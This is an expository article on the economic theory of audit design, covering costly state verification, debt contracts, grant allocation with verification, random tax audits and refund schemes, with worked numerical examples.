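# Designing audits that keep reports honest: costly state verification, allocation with audits, and audit rates under fixed rules

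## What the designer of an audit has to decide

Audit design is the part of economic theory that deals with decisions based on reports that are costly to check. It belongs to mechanism design, which studies how to set rules for people who hold private information and use it in their own interest. Tax offices, banks, insurers and welfare agencies all rely on reports from people who know the facts better than they do and gain from a particular answer, and checking every report may cost more than it saves. The theory goes back to Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), a study of loans and insurance.

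### Three cases

Townsend's borrower is a firm with an investment project, and only the firm sees what the project earns. A lender might agree to take more in good years and less in bad ones, which would spread the risk. But if the firm could cut its payment by reporting a bad year, it would report one every year. Accountants can establish the true earnings for a fee.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a different situation, in which a funding agency has one grant and several applicants. Every applicant wants the grant, whether or not theirs is the best project, and each knows far more than the agency about the chance of a breakthrough. The agency can investigate an applicant's work at a cost. Asking researchers to pay for grants would be odd, so the agency cannot use prices to sort them. A government choosing a town for a new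 hospital faces much the same problem, as does a dean with one job slot and several departments.

The third case is a benefit with a limit on wealth. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), an American programme that pays monthly cash to poor people who are old, blind or disabled. According to AARP's *What financial resources count for SSI eligibility?*, a single recipient may own at most $2,000 in countable assets, and the federal payment in 2026 is up to $994 a month. Someone with $5,000 in savings therefore has much to gain by reporting $1,500.

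The Department for Work and Pensions, in *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), estimated that Britain overpaid £9.9 billion in benefits in the financial year ending 2026, or 3.2% of its spending on them. That figure includes both lies and honest mistakes, and no threat of an audit would deter the mistakes. The Evesham Observer's *Benefit Fraudsters Cost Taxpayers £25 Million a Week* reports that the department attributed £1.325 billion to undeclared savings and other assets alone.

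### The vocabulary

In each case one party, the *principal*, decides on the basis of reports and can pay to check them. The *agents* are the parties with private information. An agent's *type* is the fact it knows privately, such as the firm's profit, the merit of the research project or the claimant's savings. An agent sends a *report* of its type, which may be false. An *audit*, which many of the papers call "verification" or a "check", reveals the type at a cost. The *audit rate* is the probability that the principal audits a given report. A *transfer* is a payment between agent and principal. A *penalty* is whatever an agent loses when an audit exposes a lie, which may be a fine, a repayment or the grant itself.

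A *mechanism* is the full set of rules for what agents report, whom the principal audits, and who gets or pays what. Economists predict behaviour under these rules by finding an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no one gains by changing only their own. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no agent gains by lying when the others tell the truth, which makes it an equilibrium for everyone to be honest. *Commitment* is the principal's ability to bind itself to an audit plan before the reports arrive. The main models behind all three cases assume commitment.

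### How often to audit

Suppose a false report brings an agent 1,000 more than the truth would. If an audit exposes the lie, the agent repays the 1,000 and also pays a fine of 3,000, so the audit costs them 4,000. At an audit rate of 20% the lie brings in 1,000 and costs 800 on average, and lying pays. At 30% the average cost is 1,200 and it doesn't. The two sides balance at one quarter. In general, for a gain *g*, a loss *L* and an audit rate *a*, the principal deters the lie if

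*a* × *L* ≥ *g*, or *a* ≥ *g* / *L*.

The loss has to include the repayment. A designer who divided the gain by the fine alone would get one third and audit more often than necessary.

Das and colleagues build this condition into a whole schedule of payments. An agent who falsely reports type *k* receives pay(*k*), faces an audit with probability *p*(*k*) and in that event loses pen(*k*). On average the lie is worth pay(*k*) − *p*(*k*) × pen(*k*), while an honest agent of type *i* simply receives pay(*i*). Honesty is at least as good when

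*p*(*k*) ≥ (pay(*k*) − pay(*i*)) / pen(*k*).

The agent with the lowest entitlement gains the most from any given false claim, so the audit rate for that claim must be high enough to deter that agent. If a scheme pays 200, 600 or 1,200 and an agent loses 4,000 for any exposed lie, the principal must audit a quarter of the claims for 1,200 and a tenth of the claims for 600 to keep everyone honest. Claims for 200 need no audits, since no one gains by understating what they are due.

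Audit rates vary widely under real penalties. Das and colleagues cite Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, a $5 toll requires an audit rate of just under 5%. They also cite Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. If the whole turnover counts as the gain, the required rate is between 10% and 20%. If the only penalty is repaying the overpayment, gain and loss are equal, and the principal has to audit everyone.

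Under the formula, the designer can save money by raising the penalty and auditing less. Townsend noticed that if there is no limit to how badly off a liar can end up, the audit rate can be as close to zero as the designer likes, though not zero, because then there would be no threat. Much of the later theory exists because penalties do have limits; for example, a claimant with $5,000 in the bank cannot pay a fine of $400,000.

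A funder that cannot impose fines can still use the condition, because an applicant caught lying loses the grant. Suppose a weak applicant who reports honestly wins 20% of the time, and a report of high merit wins 60% of the time. Without audits, lying would raise the weak applicant's chance of winning by 40 percentage points. To remove that gain, the incentive constraint of Ben-Porath and colleagues requires that at least 40 of every 100 high-merit reports win only after passing an audit, which is two thirds of the 60 that win.

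All this assumes that agents know the audit rate and care only about their average gain, that an audit catches every lie, and that being audited leaves an honest agent no worse off. At an audit rate of exactly one quarter, the agent in the first example is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Many models assume that indifferent agents tell the truth. Das and colleagues assume that they do whatever hurts the principal most, so their principal has to audit slightly more often.

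The condition also does not show whether deterrence saves more than it costs. Suppose 100 people would claim the higher benefit if there were no audits, 20 of them falsely, and each audit costs 300. Auditing a quarter of claims deters the 20 false ones, so the principal audits only people who told the truth. Auditing 20 of the 80 honest claims costs 6,000 and saves 20,000 in false payments. If only 5 of the 100 would have lied, the audits cost 7,125 and save 5,000.

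### Why it is usually enough to study honest reports

A designer could use far more complicated rules than "report your type and we may audit you", such as several rounds of interviews or audits that depend on the results of earlier audits. The revelation principle is the standard way to avoid searching through all of them. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, states the principle that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also come from an incentive compatible *direct* mechanism, one that simply asks agents for their types.

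The proof starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria, in which an agent of type *t* sends the message *m*(*t*). In a new mechanism, agents name a type instead, and the principal treats a report of *t′* exactly as it would have treated the message *m*(*t′*). An agent of type *t* who falsely names *t′* therefore gets what *m*(*t′*) would have brought in the original mechanism. The agent would not have gained by sending that message, because sending *m*(*t*) was an equilibrium. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, with the same outcome as before.

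This argument has a gap when there are audits, because the outcome then depends on the truth as well as on the messages. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out in a footnote that the usual version of the principle does not apply to games with verification. Suppose a funder interviews an applicant, audits them, and then interviews them again. In the direct version, an applicant of merit 3 reports merit 8, and the audit shows 3. The funder is then supposed to fill in the second interview with the answers an applicant of merit 8 would have given. But an audit would never have shown 3 for an applicant of merit 8, so the original equilibrium does not specify those answers.

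Townsend had dealt with a simpler version of the problem in 1979 without using the revelation principle. His contract specifies when an audit takes place and what the firm pays in each case. He called it *consistent* if the firm, acting in its own interest, asks for an audit and pays just as the contract provides. His first lemma gives the test. The firm must pay one constant sum whenever there is no audit, and when there is one, its payment plus the audit cost must come to less than that sum. Consider a contract that demands 60 from a firm that earned 100 and 40 from a firm that earned 80, with no audit in either case. The firm that earned 100 will pay 40. Both sides can see this coming, so they have really agreed on 40 in both cases and may as well write that down. Hence the second lemma: for every contract there is a consistent one that leads to the same allocation. (A constant payment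 with an audit when the firm pays less is already close to an ordinary debt contract.)

Townsend found the reduction less simple for random audits, where the principal audits a given report with a probability between zero and one. Relabelling the reports is sometimes enough, but other cases require a modified game. Townsend's *Information constrained insurance* (1988) extended the revelation principle to a class of models with audits, but that class does not include the funder's problem.

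Ben-Porath and colleagues give the missing proof in their online appendix. In the new mechanism, applicants report their types, and the principal simulates the original mechanism as if the reports were true, carrying out a real audit whenever the simulation requires one. If an audit exposes a lie, the principal picks any moves the liar could have made from that point and finishes the simulation. A liar therefore gets exactly the same payoff as from some deviation in the original mechanism. None of those deviations was profitable, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

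The appendix then simplifies the mechanism further. Because audits are perfect, the principal can carry them all out at once. The principal may as well give an exposed liar nothing, since no one lies in an honest equilibrium and the penalty is never imposed. Auditing an applicant who would lose anyway is pointless. Even a very elaborate mechanism therefore reduces to two probabilities for each applicant and each set of reports: that the applicant wins, and that the applicant wins after an audit. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) applies the same reasoning about penalties to group decisions. This reasoning requires that audits never condemn an honest agent.

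The revelation principle can fail more plainly when agents have to produce evidence themselves. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) gives an example in which two types both want the better of two outcomes, but only one has the document that earns it. Asking for the document separates them, whereas asking only for their type does not, because both can give the same answer. The paper's remedy is to treat showing the document as an action that the mechanism can require alongside the report. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, also prove a revelation principle for imperfect tests, in a model where the principal chooses the test and any agent can fail it on purpose.

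Even when the revelation principle holds, it guarantees only that honesty is *one* equilibrium, and the agents may have another in which they lie. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proved for mechanisms without audits that the principle holds in every environment only if the principal assumes that agents will play the equilibrium the principal likes best. Das and colleagues instead assume that agents settle on the worst equilibrium for the principal, so they cannot consider only honest reports and have to work out who lies under each audit plan. The principal may also not know how common each type is. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies repeated allocation without that knowledge, where the usual reduction to a direct mechanism is unavailable because the direct mechanism depends on the unknown distribution of types.

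### Which model fits

Whether money can change hands matters most. If it can, the principal can make agents' payments depend on their reports, and the problem is the one Townsend studied. Often payments are impossible or wouldn't help. Ben-Porath and colleagues observe that when an applicant's desire for a grant is unrelated to the merit of the project, giving the grant to the applicant who wants it most is no better for the funder than drawing lots.

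How much a liar can lose also matters. A funder that audits before awarding a grant can withhold all of it. One that learns the truth only afterwards may recover only part of it, and Erlanson and Kleiner cite a 2017 model by Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk that assumes this limit. The weaker the penalty, the more often the funder has to audit, and if the penalty is weak enough, even auditing everyone won't keep reports honest.

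The design also depends on how many agents are competing. Townsend's basic model has one borrower, whose report affects no one else's chances. When several applicants want one grant, each report affects the others' chances, and the principal needs fewer audits if it chooses a favoured applicant in advance, who gets the grant unless another makes a strong enough claim. The many SSI claimants do not compete for payments, because paying one does not use up another's payment, but they may compete for the attention of a limited number of auditors.

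The law usually fixes a benefits agency's payments and penalties, so the agency can choose only its audit rates. Technology can affect that choice. Since 4 May 2026, the Social Security Administration has required a check of bank accounts for every SSI claim it allows, whatever the claimant reported. Its manual, *Checking and Savings Accounts* (2026), describes a semi-automated search that also finds undisclosed accounts. The audit rate for bank balances on successful claims is therefore now meant to be 100%. Cash also counts towards SSI's resource limit, but a bank search cannot detect cash kept at home.

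Last, the designer has to decide whether the principal can commit to the audit plan. If the plan works, every report is true, and the principal then has to pay for audits that only confirm what it already believes. A principal free to reconsider would skip them, and agents who expected that would lie. *Social Insurance, Information Revelation, and Lack of Commitment* describes a related temptation for governments, which may use what they learn to abandon policies they would have wanted to promise. The revelation principle fails there too, because agents have less reason to be truthful with a principal who can change the rules after hearing their reports.

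## When to audit if money can change hands

Most borrowers owe the same repayment whether they have a good year or a bad one, and pay less only if they default. This is puzzling because a fixed repayment leaves the borrower with nearly all the risk, and people who dislike risk can usually gain by sharing it. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, shows that if both parties could see the borrower's income, the lender's share of each extra dollar should equal the borrower's risk aversion divided by the sum of the two parties' risk aversions. If the borrower is three times as risk-averse as the lender, the lender should get 75 cents of every extra dollar. A fixed repayment is right only for a borrower who doesn't mind risk at all. Lacker, in *Why Is There Debt?* (1991), considered that implausible, since borrowers do not seem less risk-averse than lenders and may well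 face more risk.

Lending is harder when the lender cannot see the borrower's income. Lacker describes a farmer who borrows wheat in spring and repays it after a harvest that the farmer can partly hide. The repayment cannot rise with the harvest, because a farmer with a large harvest would display a small one. The best the two can do is agree on a constant repayment no larger than the worst harvest would cover. If the worst harvest is nothing, nobody will lend. Audits make larger loans possible, because a borrower who cannot pay can then prove it.

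### Townsend's contract

Townsend's model has a principal (a lender or an insurer) and an agent (a firm or a policyholder). The principal's income is fixed. The agent's income *y* is random, and both parties know the odds, but only the agent will see the result. Before the agent sees it, they sign a contract that specifies a transfer *g*(*y*) from the agent to the principal for every possible income and a set *S* of incomes that require an audit. If the transfer is negative, the principal pays the agent.

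After learning its income *y*, the agent announces whether there will be an audit. If there is one, the agent pays for it, the principal learns *y* without error, and the agent transfers *g*(*y*). If there is none, the agent pays the smallest sum the contract allows for any unaudited income, so the transfer without an audit is always the same amount, *C*.

Townsend's first lemma also requires *g*(*y*) plus the audit cost to be less than *C* for every *y* in *S*, because otherwise the firm would not ask for an audit. Suppose *C* is 60 and an audit costs 10. If the contract sets a transfer of 55 at an audited income of 80, the firm would pay 65 in total with an audit, so it will pay 60 without one.

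A firm with a high income gains nothing by claiming the lower payment, because the audit would show that it still owed 60, and it would have paid for the audit as well. Unlike most taxpayers, agents in this model want to be audited, because an audit lets them prove that they should pay less. It matters little who pays the auditor because, as Townsend points out, the parties can shift the cost between them by adjusting the transfers.

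### Why the audits fall on the lowest incomes

Nothing so far rules out a contract that audits middling incomes but not the lowest. Suppose a risk-averse firm is equally likely to earn 30, 60 or 90, its lender is risk-neutral (cares only about the average), and an audit costs 3. Under one possible contract, the firm pays the lender 10 without an audit if it earned 30 or 90. If it earned 60, it asks for an audit, pays the lender 4 and also pays for the audit. The firm then keeps 20, 53 or 80.

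The audit could instead come at the lowest income, with the firm paying 4 after an audit if it earned 30, and 10 otherwise. The firm would then keep 23, 50 or 80. The lender's receipts, the cost of audits and the firm's average would be the same as before, but the firm would keep more in its worst year, which a risk-averse firm prefers.

Townsend's Proposition 3.2 extends this argument to a continuous range of incomes, showing that an optimal contract audits all incomes below some cutoff. If a contract audits any other set of incomes, moving that set to the bottom of the range while keeping its total probability fixed makes the firm's consumption less spread out around the same average, so the original contract was not optimal. The proposition assumes that every audit costs the same and that the principal is risk-neutral and rich enough to make every payment the contract might require. Under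 these assumptions, the agent keeps the same amount at every audited income, and the principal absorbs all the variation in those incomes.

Proposition 3.1 allows the principal to be risk-averse too, but it needs a different kind of audit cost. It treats the contract as insurance. The agent always pays a premium *C*, and after an audit the principal pays out a sum *I*. The cost of the audit depends on *I*. It starts from zero, never rises more slowly as the payout grows, and takes less than a dollar out of the first dollar paid. Call that first cost *k*. Whether the contract should pay anything at income *y* depends on whether

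(1 − *k*) × *u*(*y* − *C*) > *θ* × *v*(*w* + *C*).

Here *u* is the value of an extra dollar to the agent, *v* is its value to the principal, *w* is the principal's own income, and *θ* is the weight the contract puts on the principal's interests. An extra dollar is worth more to a poorer agent, so the left side falls as *y* rises. The right side doesn't depend on *y*, so the two sides are equal at one income. Payouts and audits happen only below that income.

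Townsend admits he chose a cost tied to the transfer partly because it made the mathematics easier. The fixed cost seems more natural for an accountant's bill, so Proposition 3.2 is probably the better guide to lending. A cost that grows with the claim suits insurance better, since a large loss may take longer to assess than a small one.

If the contract is a loan, either result describes a bond. The firm pays *C* in good years, and in bad years it defaults, goes through a costly audit and pays less. If the contract is insurance, it has a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. With a highest possible income of 100 and a cutoff of 80, the policyholder files no claim for a loss below 20. In Townsend's example, the insurer is risk-neutral and the audit costs a constant fraction of the payout. If that fraction is a fifth, a policyholder who loses 40 receives 25 and spends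 5 of it on the audit, which brings an income of 60 back to 80, before the premium. The insurer also restores income to 80 after larger losses, until it runs out of money. As the fraction falls to zero, the contract approaches full insurance with an audit for almost every loss, and as the fraction approaches one, the insurance disappears.

Earlier work on insurance derived deductibles by assuming that insurers charge more than the expected payout and that payouts cannot be negative. In Townsend's model, audit costs replace the extra charge, and the agent's ability to stay silent rules out negative payouts. The deductible also depends on the parties deciding on each audit after the agent knows its income. If they had to decide beforehand whether to pay for verification of every income, the agent would get either complete insurance or none.

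In *The Dynamic Structure of Optimal Debt Contracts*, Chang (1990) found that audits in a two-period model still cover only incomes below a cutoff, and identified conditions under which the best contract resembles a bond with coupons or a right to repay early.

Outside shareholders are entitled to part of every profit and have to verify each one, so shares require more audits than debt. Townsend thought this might help explain why firms with few owners borrow, but acknowledged that the model cannot account for large companies that have both bonds and publicly traded shares.

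### Standard debt

An owner who defaults under Townsend's loan contract may keep something, or even receive money from the lender, because the owner is risk-averse and the contract also insures the owner. Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, derived a contract much closer to an ordinary loan. In their basic model, both parties are risk-neutral and competition limits lenders to a normal return. The best contract is *standard debt*, in which the borrower promises a fixed sum, the *face value*. If the borrower's income covers that sum, the lender is paid in full and does not audit. If it doesn't, the lender audits and takes everything.

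When the parties are risk-neutral, neither gains from moving a dollar from a good year to a bad one, so audits are the only waste a contract can avoid. Villamil describes the proof as a search for the contract that yields a given expected repayment at the lowest expected audit cost. *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts* (Attar and Campioni, 2002) sets out the steps.

The repayment without an audit has to be constant, for the same reason as before. A borrower who earned less than that constant cannot pay it, so the lender must audit every such borrower. Auditing anyone else is a waste. If the contract grants a discount after an audit to a borrower who could have paid in full, the parties can cancel the audit, have that borrower pay the standard sum, and use the extra money to reduce what all borrowers pay. Default is as rare as possible when the lender seizes everything a defaulting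 borrower has, because taking any money the contract would have left that borrower lets the lender accept a lower face value, which more borrowers can pay.

A numerical example shows how much this saves. The borrower has no money and a project whose income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so it averages 50. The lender must receive 36 on average, after paying 10 for each audit. Whatever contract they choose, the borrower keeps on average

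50 − 36 − 10 × (probability of an audit).

With standard debt, the face value has to be 60. The borrower pays it in full 40% of the time, which brings in 24 on average. In the other 60% of cases, the lender takes the borrower's income, which averages 30 and so adds 18. The lender collects 42 in total and spends 6 on audits, which leaves the required 36. The borrower keeps 8 on average.

Suppose instead that the lender takes a share of the profit. The repayment now depends on income at every level, so the lender has to audit every time. With an audit cost of 10, the lender needs 46 out of an average income of 50, a 92% share, which leaves the borrower with 4 on average.

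A more lenient kind of debt lies between the two. If the lender takes only seven eighths of the income in default, the face value has to rise to 80 to make up for the eighth it gives up. The borrower then defaults more often, and the lender audits 80% of the time.

| Contract | Probability of an audit | Average audit cost | Borrower keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 60, lender takes everything in default | 60% | 6 | 8 |
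| Debt of 80, lender takes seven eighths in default | 80% | 8 | 6 |
| 92% of the profit | 100% | 10 | 4 |

The borrower is better off under the harshest treatment of default, because leniency raises the face value and leads to more audits. If the lender took less than seven eighths in default, no face value would bring in 36, so there would be no loan on those terms.

### How much to lend

Even the best debt contract wastes money on audits, and this limits how much anyone can borrow. In the example, raising the face value from 60 helps the lender at first. Each extra unit brings in one more unit from every borrower who can still pay in full, but it also raises the probability of an audit by one percentage point, which costs 0.1. At a face value of 90, only 10% of borrowers can pay in full, so the gain equals the cost. The lender then receives 40.5 on average, the most that any face value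 can bring in. A borrower who needs a loan that costs the lender 41 will not get one at any interest rate, although the project earns 50 on average. According to Villamil, Williamson used a version of the model to show that this kind of credit rationing can persist in equilibrium.

Gale and Hellwig also let the parties choose the size of the investment. They proved that it is never larger than it would be if the lender could see the income for free, and is strictly smaller whenever there is some chance of a costly bankruptcy. At the larger size, the last dollar invested only just earns its cost, so investing slightly less loses almost nothing, and the smaller debt makes default less likely.

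Suppose, for example, that an investment of *x* earns 10√*x* on average, that the income is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice that average, that an audit costs 10 and that there is no interest. If everyone could see the income, the best investment would be 25, which earns 50. With audits, a borrower who has to raise all the money does best by investing roughly 21.5, or about 14% less. The smaller project earns about 0.13 less profit but saves about 0.27 in expected audit costs, so the borrower gains little by underinvesting.

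Borrowers can avoid much of the waste by using their own money. In the first example, a borrower who puts in 16 needs only 20 from the lender. This lowers the face value from 60 to about 26, and the probability of an audit from 60% to about 26%. As Attar and Campioni explain, the proof can assume that borrowers invest all their own wealth first, since this never makes the contract worse. However, Gale and Hellwig found that under some conditions a richer borrower chooses a smaller project.

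### Risk-averse borrowers

Taking everything in default is cheap, but it leaves the borrower with nothing in a bad year. Attar and Campioni report that when the borrower is risk-averse and the lender is not, the best contract lets the borrower keep a constant positive amount in default. The lender then recovers less in default and has to make up the difference elsewhere. Garino and Simmons (2006), in *Costly State Verification with Varying Risk Preferences and Liability*, confirmed that for a loan of a given size, the lender audits more often if the borrower is risk-averse.

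They also found that the borrower's consumption jumps downwards at the cutoff as income rises. Suppose a borrower owes 60, the cutoff is 70, and a borrower below the cutoff keeps 15 after the audit. Someone who earned 69 keeps 15, while someone who earned 71 pays 60 and keeps 11. The second borrower cannot gain by claiming to have earned 69, because the audit would reveal the true income. But destroying 2 units of income before the auditor arrives would leave that borrower 4 better off. Garino and Simmons show that the jump disappears if borrowers can destroy income, since the contract then has to remove the temptation. Real borrowers surely can destroy income, or let some of it slip away, so I would not expect to see this jump in actual loans.

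### Several lenders and several risks

Both models have a single lender. If several lenders finance one firm and each must do its own audit, giving them all the same claim is wasteful. Suppose two lenders each need 18 on average and each pays 5 per audit. With identical claims, both audit whenever income is below 60, and the borrower keeps 8, as with one lender.

Now suppose one lender is *senior*, meaning the firm must repay that lender in full before the other gets anything. The senior lender needs a face value of only about 21 and audits only when the firm's income is below that. The junior lender is owed about 34 more and audits when income is below 55. The senior lender now audits much less often, and the borrower keeps about 10.2. Winton (1995), in *Costly State Verification and Multiple Investors*, proved that with several risk-neutral investors, debt-like claims are still best, but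 they should be ranked in this way, with absolute priority for the senior ones.

A bank is another way to avoid duplicate audits. It can audit each borrower once on behalf of all its depositors, who then need to monitor only the bank. In Williamson's model, as Villamil summarises it, the bank issues debt too, and the expected cost of monitoring the bank falls towards zero as it grows.

The problem is harder when several agents have risky incomes and insure one another. Townsend starts with two such agents. When neither is audited, the transfer between them must be constant, as before. When only one is audited, the transfer can depend on that agent's income but not on the other's. When both are audited, the transfer can depend on both incomes in any way that keeps each agent willing to ask for the audit.

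Townsend could not characterise the best contract in that generality, so he required each agent's compensation to depend only on that agent's own loss, even when both agents had been audited. He gives an example of two agents with different attitudes to risk for whom the ideal transfer would violate this rule, so the restriction can leave them worse off. With more than two agents, he also required every deal to be between two parties and to depend only on their own incomes. Under these restrictions, each agent has its own cutoff and is audited only when its income falls below it. Townsend writes in a footnote that he hopes readers find the restrictions "as unpleasant as the author". They do resemble ordinary insurance, in which people pay a fixed premium and are compensated only for their own losses.

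Townsend proved that a competitive market in such insurance has an equilibrium, and that its outcome is the best the restrictions allow. But he assumed that everyone in the market takes prices as given, even though each agent is the only possible buyer of insurance on its own income. He called this assumption potentially troublesome, and conjectured but did not prove that it would become harmless in a large market.

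### Lotteries

Under all these contracts, the lender audits a given report either always or never. Townsend called this restriction perhaps the most troublesome in his paper, where he also proved that random audits can leave both parties better off. *How Good are Standard Debt Contracts?* (Boyd and Smith, 1993) adds that without the restriction, the best contract may even include defaults by borrowers who could have paid in full. The contracts also depend on the lender's commitment to audit after a default.

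Townsend's improvement comes from randomising the audit itself rather than the face value of the debt. *Random Cap* (2026), a paper on how much discretion to give an agent, describes a lottery over standard debt contracts, in which chance sets the face value and the loan then works as usual. It does not show that such lotteries are optimal when audits are costly, and in the example above they do harm. If a coin toss sets the face value at 50 or at about 76, the lender still receives 36 on average, but audits 63% of the time instead of 60%.

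## Auditing at random and rewarding the honest

Townsend used an example with two possible incomes to show that auditing at random can do better than his own deterministic contract. Under that contract, the lender audits every report of low income and no report of high income, and it can take everything from a firm it catches lying. A firm with high income then keeps something if it is honest and nothing if it lies, so it strictly prefers to tell the truth.

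If the lender audits slightly fewer than all of the low reports, a firm with the high income will still be honest. A firm with the low income owes the lender the same sum with or without an audit, so the lender loses nothing, and the firm saves the audit cost whenever it isn't audited. Townsend called this a "major criticism" of the deterministic scheme. He added that government bank inspectors, tax offices, and corporations monitoring their own divisions already audited partly at random.

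He did not work out the best random plan, because the incentive constraints were too complicated. He conjectured that the audit rate should never rise with reported income and should perhaps be zero for the highest reports.

### Half as many audits

Suppose an agent's wealth is either 20 or 100. An agent who reports 20 pays 20, an agent who reports 100 pays 60, and a liar who is caught loses everything. An honest rich agent keeps 40. A rich agent who lies keeps 80 if not audited and nothing if audited, so at an audit rate *a* the liar keeps 80 × (1 − *a*) on average. That is no more than 40 if *a* is at least one half. A deterministic plan can only audit every report of 20 or none, so it would have to audit them all to deter the lie.

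If half of the agents are rich and each audit costs 10, the principal collects 40 per agent on average. It spends 5 per agent on deterministic audits, or 2.5 on random ones. Auditing fewer than half of the low reports would reduce its net revenue. At 49%, for example, a rich agent expects to keep 40.8 by lying, more than by reporting honestly, so everyone reports 20. The principal's receipts barely change, because it seizes 100 from every liar it catches, but it now audits nearly half of all agents instead of a quarter. Its net revenue falls from 37.5 to about 34.7 per agent.

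The audit rate could be lower still if liars faced larger penalties. *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 article in Caltech's magazine, says earlier economic studies of tax evasion implied that an efficient system would torture and hang cheats. The Caltech economists ruled this out by assuming that taxes and fines together cannot exceed a taxpayer's income.

Reinganum and Wilde compared auditing tax returns purely at random with using a cutoff, under which the tax office audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and no one else. The cutoff raised more revenue at less cost. Their colleagues Border and Sobel then looked for the best of all possible audit plans.

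### Payments before and after the audit

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies a principal who wants to extract money from an agent of unknown wealth. Both are risk-neutral. The principal sets the agent's payments before and after an audit, and the probability of an audit. It can use only monetary incentives and never make a net payment to the agent. The subtitle describes this as a theory of "auditing and plunder", although the working paper, *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder* (1985), described the principal as the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax office.

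A scheme is *efficient* if no other scheme collects at least as much from every type with no more audits, unless the two are equivalent. In an efficient scheme, wealthier agents pay more before the audit and are audited less often. Audits are generally random, and some agents get money back when an audit confirms their report.

The rebate helps even though it goes to people who owed the money, and an example with a third level of wealth shows why. Suppose agents have 20, 60 or 100, and the principal wants them to pay 20, 44 and 60 on average. It could charge everyone who reports 60 a flat 44. A rich agent who falsely reported 60 would then lose 100 if audited and 44 if not. The principal would have to audit about 29% of these reports to raise that agent's average loss to 60, the amount an honest rich agent pays.

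Alternatively, it can charge 52.4 for a report of 60 and return all of it if an audit confirms the report. At an audit rate of 16%, honest agents still pay 44 on average. A rich liar loses 100 if audited and 52.4 if not, which again averages 60. The rebate cuts the audit rate by almost half because liars face the higher charge that funds it but never receive it.

| Wealth | Payment without an audit | Audit rate | Payment after an honest audit | Average payment |
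|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 52.4 | 16% | 0 | 44 |
| 100 | 60 | 0% | no audits | 60 |

Only the middle group gets rebates. The principal wants everything the poorest agents have, and it never audits the richest.

### The audit rates, step by step

In *Tight Samurai Accountant*, Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) derive these results more simply. In their version, the agent hands over all the wealth it admits to having, which proves that it has at least that much. The principal may then audit. If it finds more wealth, it seizes everything. Otherwise, it pays a refund, which can depend on whether it audited.

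Let *R*(*x*) be the average payment of an honest agent with wealth *x*. Suppose an agent who reports *y* gets no refund without an audit. A richer agent who makes the same report loses *x* with an audit and *y* without one. To deter that agent, the audit rate *a* must satisfy

*a* × *x* + (1 − *a*) × *y* ≥ *R*(*x*), or *a* ≥ (*R*(*x*) − *y*) / (*x* − *y*).

With wealth of 20 or 100, this rate is 40/80, or one half, as found above. With more types, the principal has to use the highest rate needed for any richer agent.

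For higher reports, even a full refund after an audit may not bring the average payment down to *R*(*y*), so the principal must also give some money back without an audit. The condition then becomes

*a* ≥ (*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)) / (*x* + *τ*),

where *τ* is the amount of its own money that the principal can add to a refund. Border and Sobel's ban on net payments makes *τ* zero, and the rate for a report of 60 is then 16/100. If the principal could add 40 of its own, the rate would fall to about 11%. The principal needs to satisfy both conditions, so it uses whichever rate is higher.

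Kattwinkel and Preusser see their new insight as the order in which the principal should use its instruments. Refunds after an audit should come first, because only honest agents receive them. Refunds without an audit make lying more attractive, so the principal should use them only once it cannot raise refunds after an audit any further.

In an efficient scheme, every agent except the poorest pays exactly what its most tempting lie would cost on average. If the truth were strictly better for one of these agents, the principal could take more from that agent or audit less. In the three-level example, an agent with 60 is indifferent between the truth and a report of 20, and an agent with 100 between the truth and a report of 60. A report of 20 would cost the richest agent 68 on average, which is more than it pays by telling the truth. The poorest agent has no one poorer to imitate and pays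 everything it has.

This also limits how progressive the payments can be. Suppose the principal wanted average payments of 20, 30 and 60. It would have to audit half of the reports of 20 to deter the richest agents from making them. At that rate, an agent with 60 would lose 40 on average by reporting 20, so the principal could charge that agent 40 instead of 30 without auditing more reports of 20. The higher charge would also make a report of 60 less attractive to the richest agents, so the principal could cut its audit rate from 30% to 20%.

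Efficient payments therefore rise with wealth at a constant or falling rate. For a tax, this means marginal rates never increase with income, though in many real income taxes they do. Chander and Wilde (1998), in *A General Characterization of Optimal Income Tax Enforcement*, found the same shape for various possible aims of the principal and concluded that equity and efficiency conflict. In their model, marginal tax rates determine audit rates, and milder penalties make enforcement more expensive. *Risk Aversion and Income Tax Enforcement* reports that these results largely hold when taxpayers dislike risk.

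Efficiency is defined by comparing schemes' revenue and audit rates. Kattwinkel and Preusser instead compare schemes by the principal's profit from each type and the loss each type would suffer from its best lie. They call a scheme *tight* if no other scheme does at least as well on both measures for every type and better on some measure for some type. For any scheme there is a tight one that does at least as well on both measures, and every tight scheme is efficient. A principal who wants the highest profit can therefore consider only tight schemes, however wealth is distributed, but must know the distribution to choose the best of them.

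The note also explains how to build an efficient scheme when wealth can take any value in a range. The designer chooses a curve of average payments that starts at the lowest wealth, never falls, never gets steeper and never exceeds the agent's wealth. The two formulas then give the audit rates, and suitable refunds always exist.

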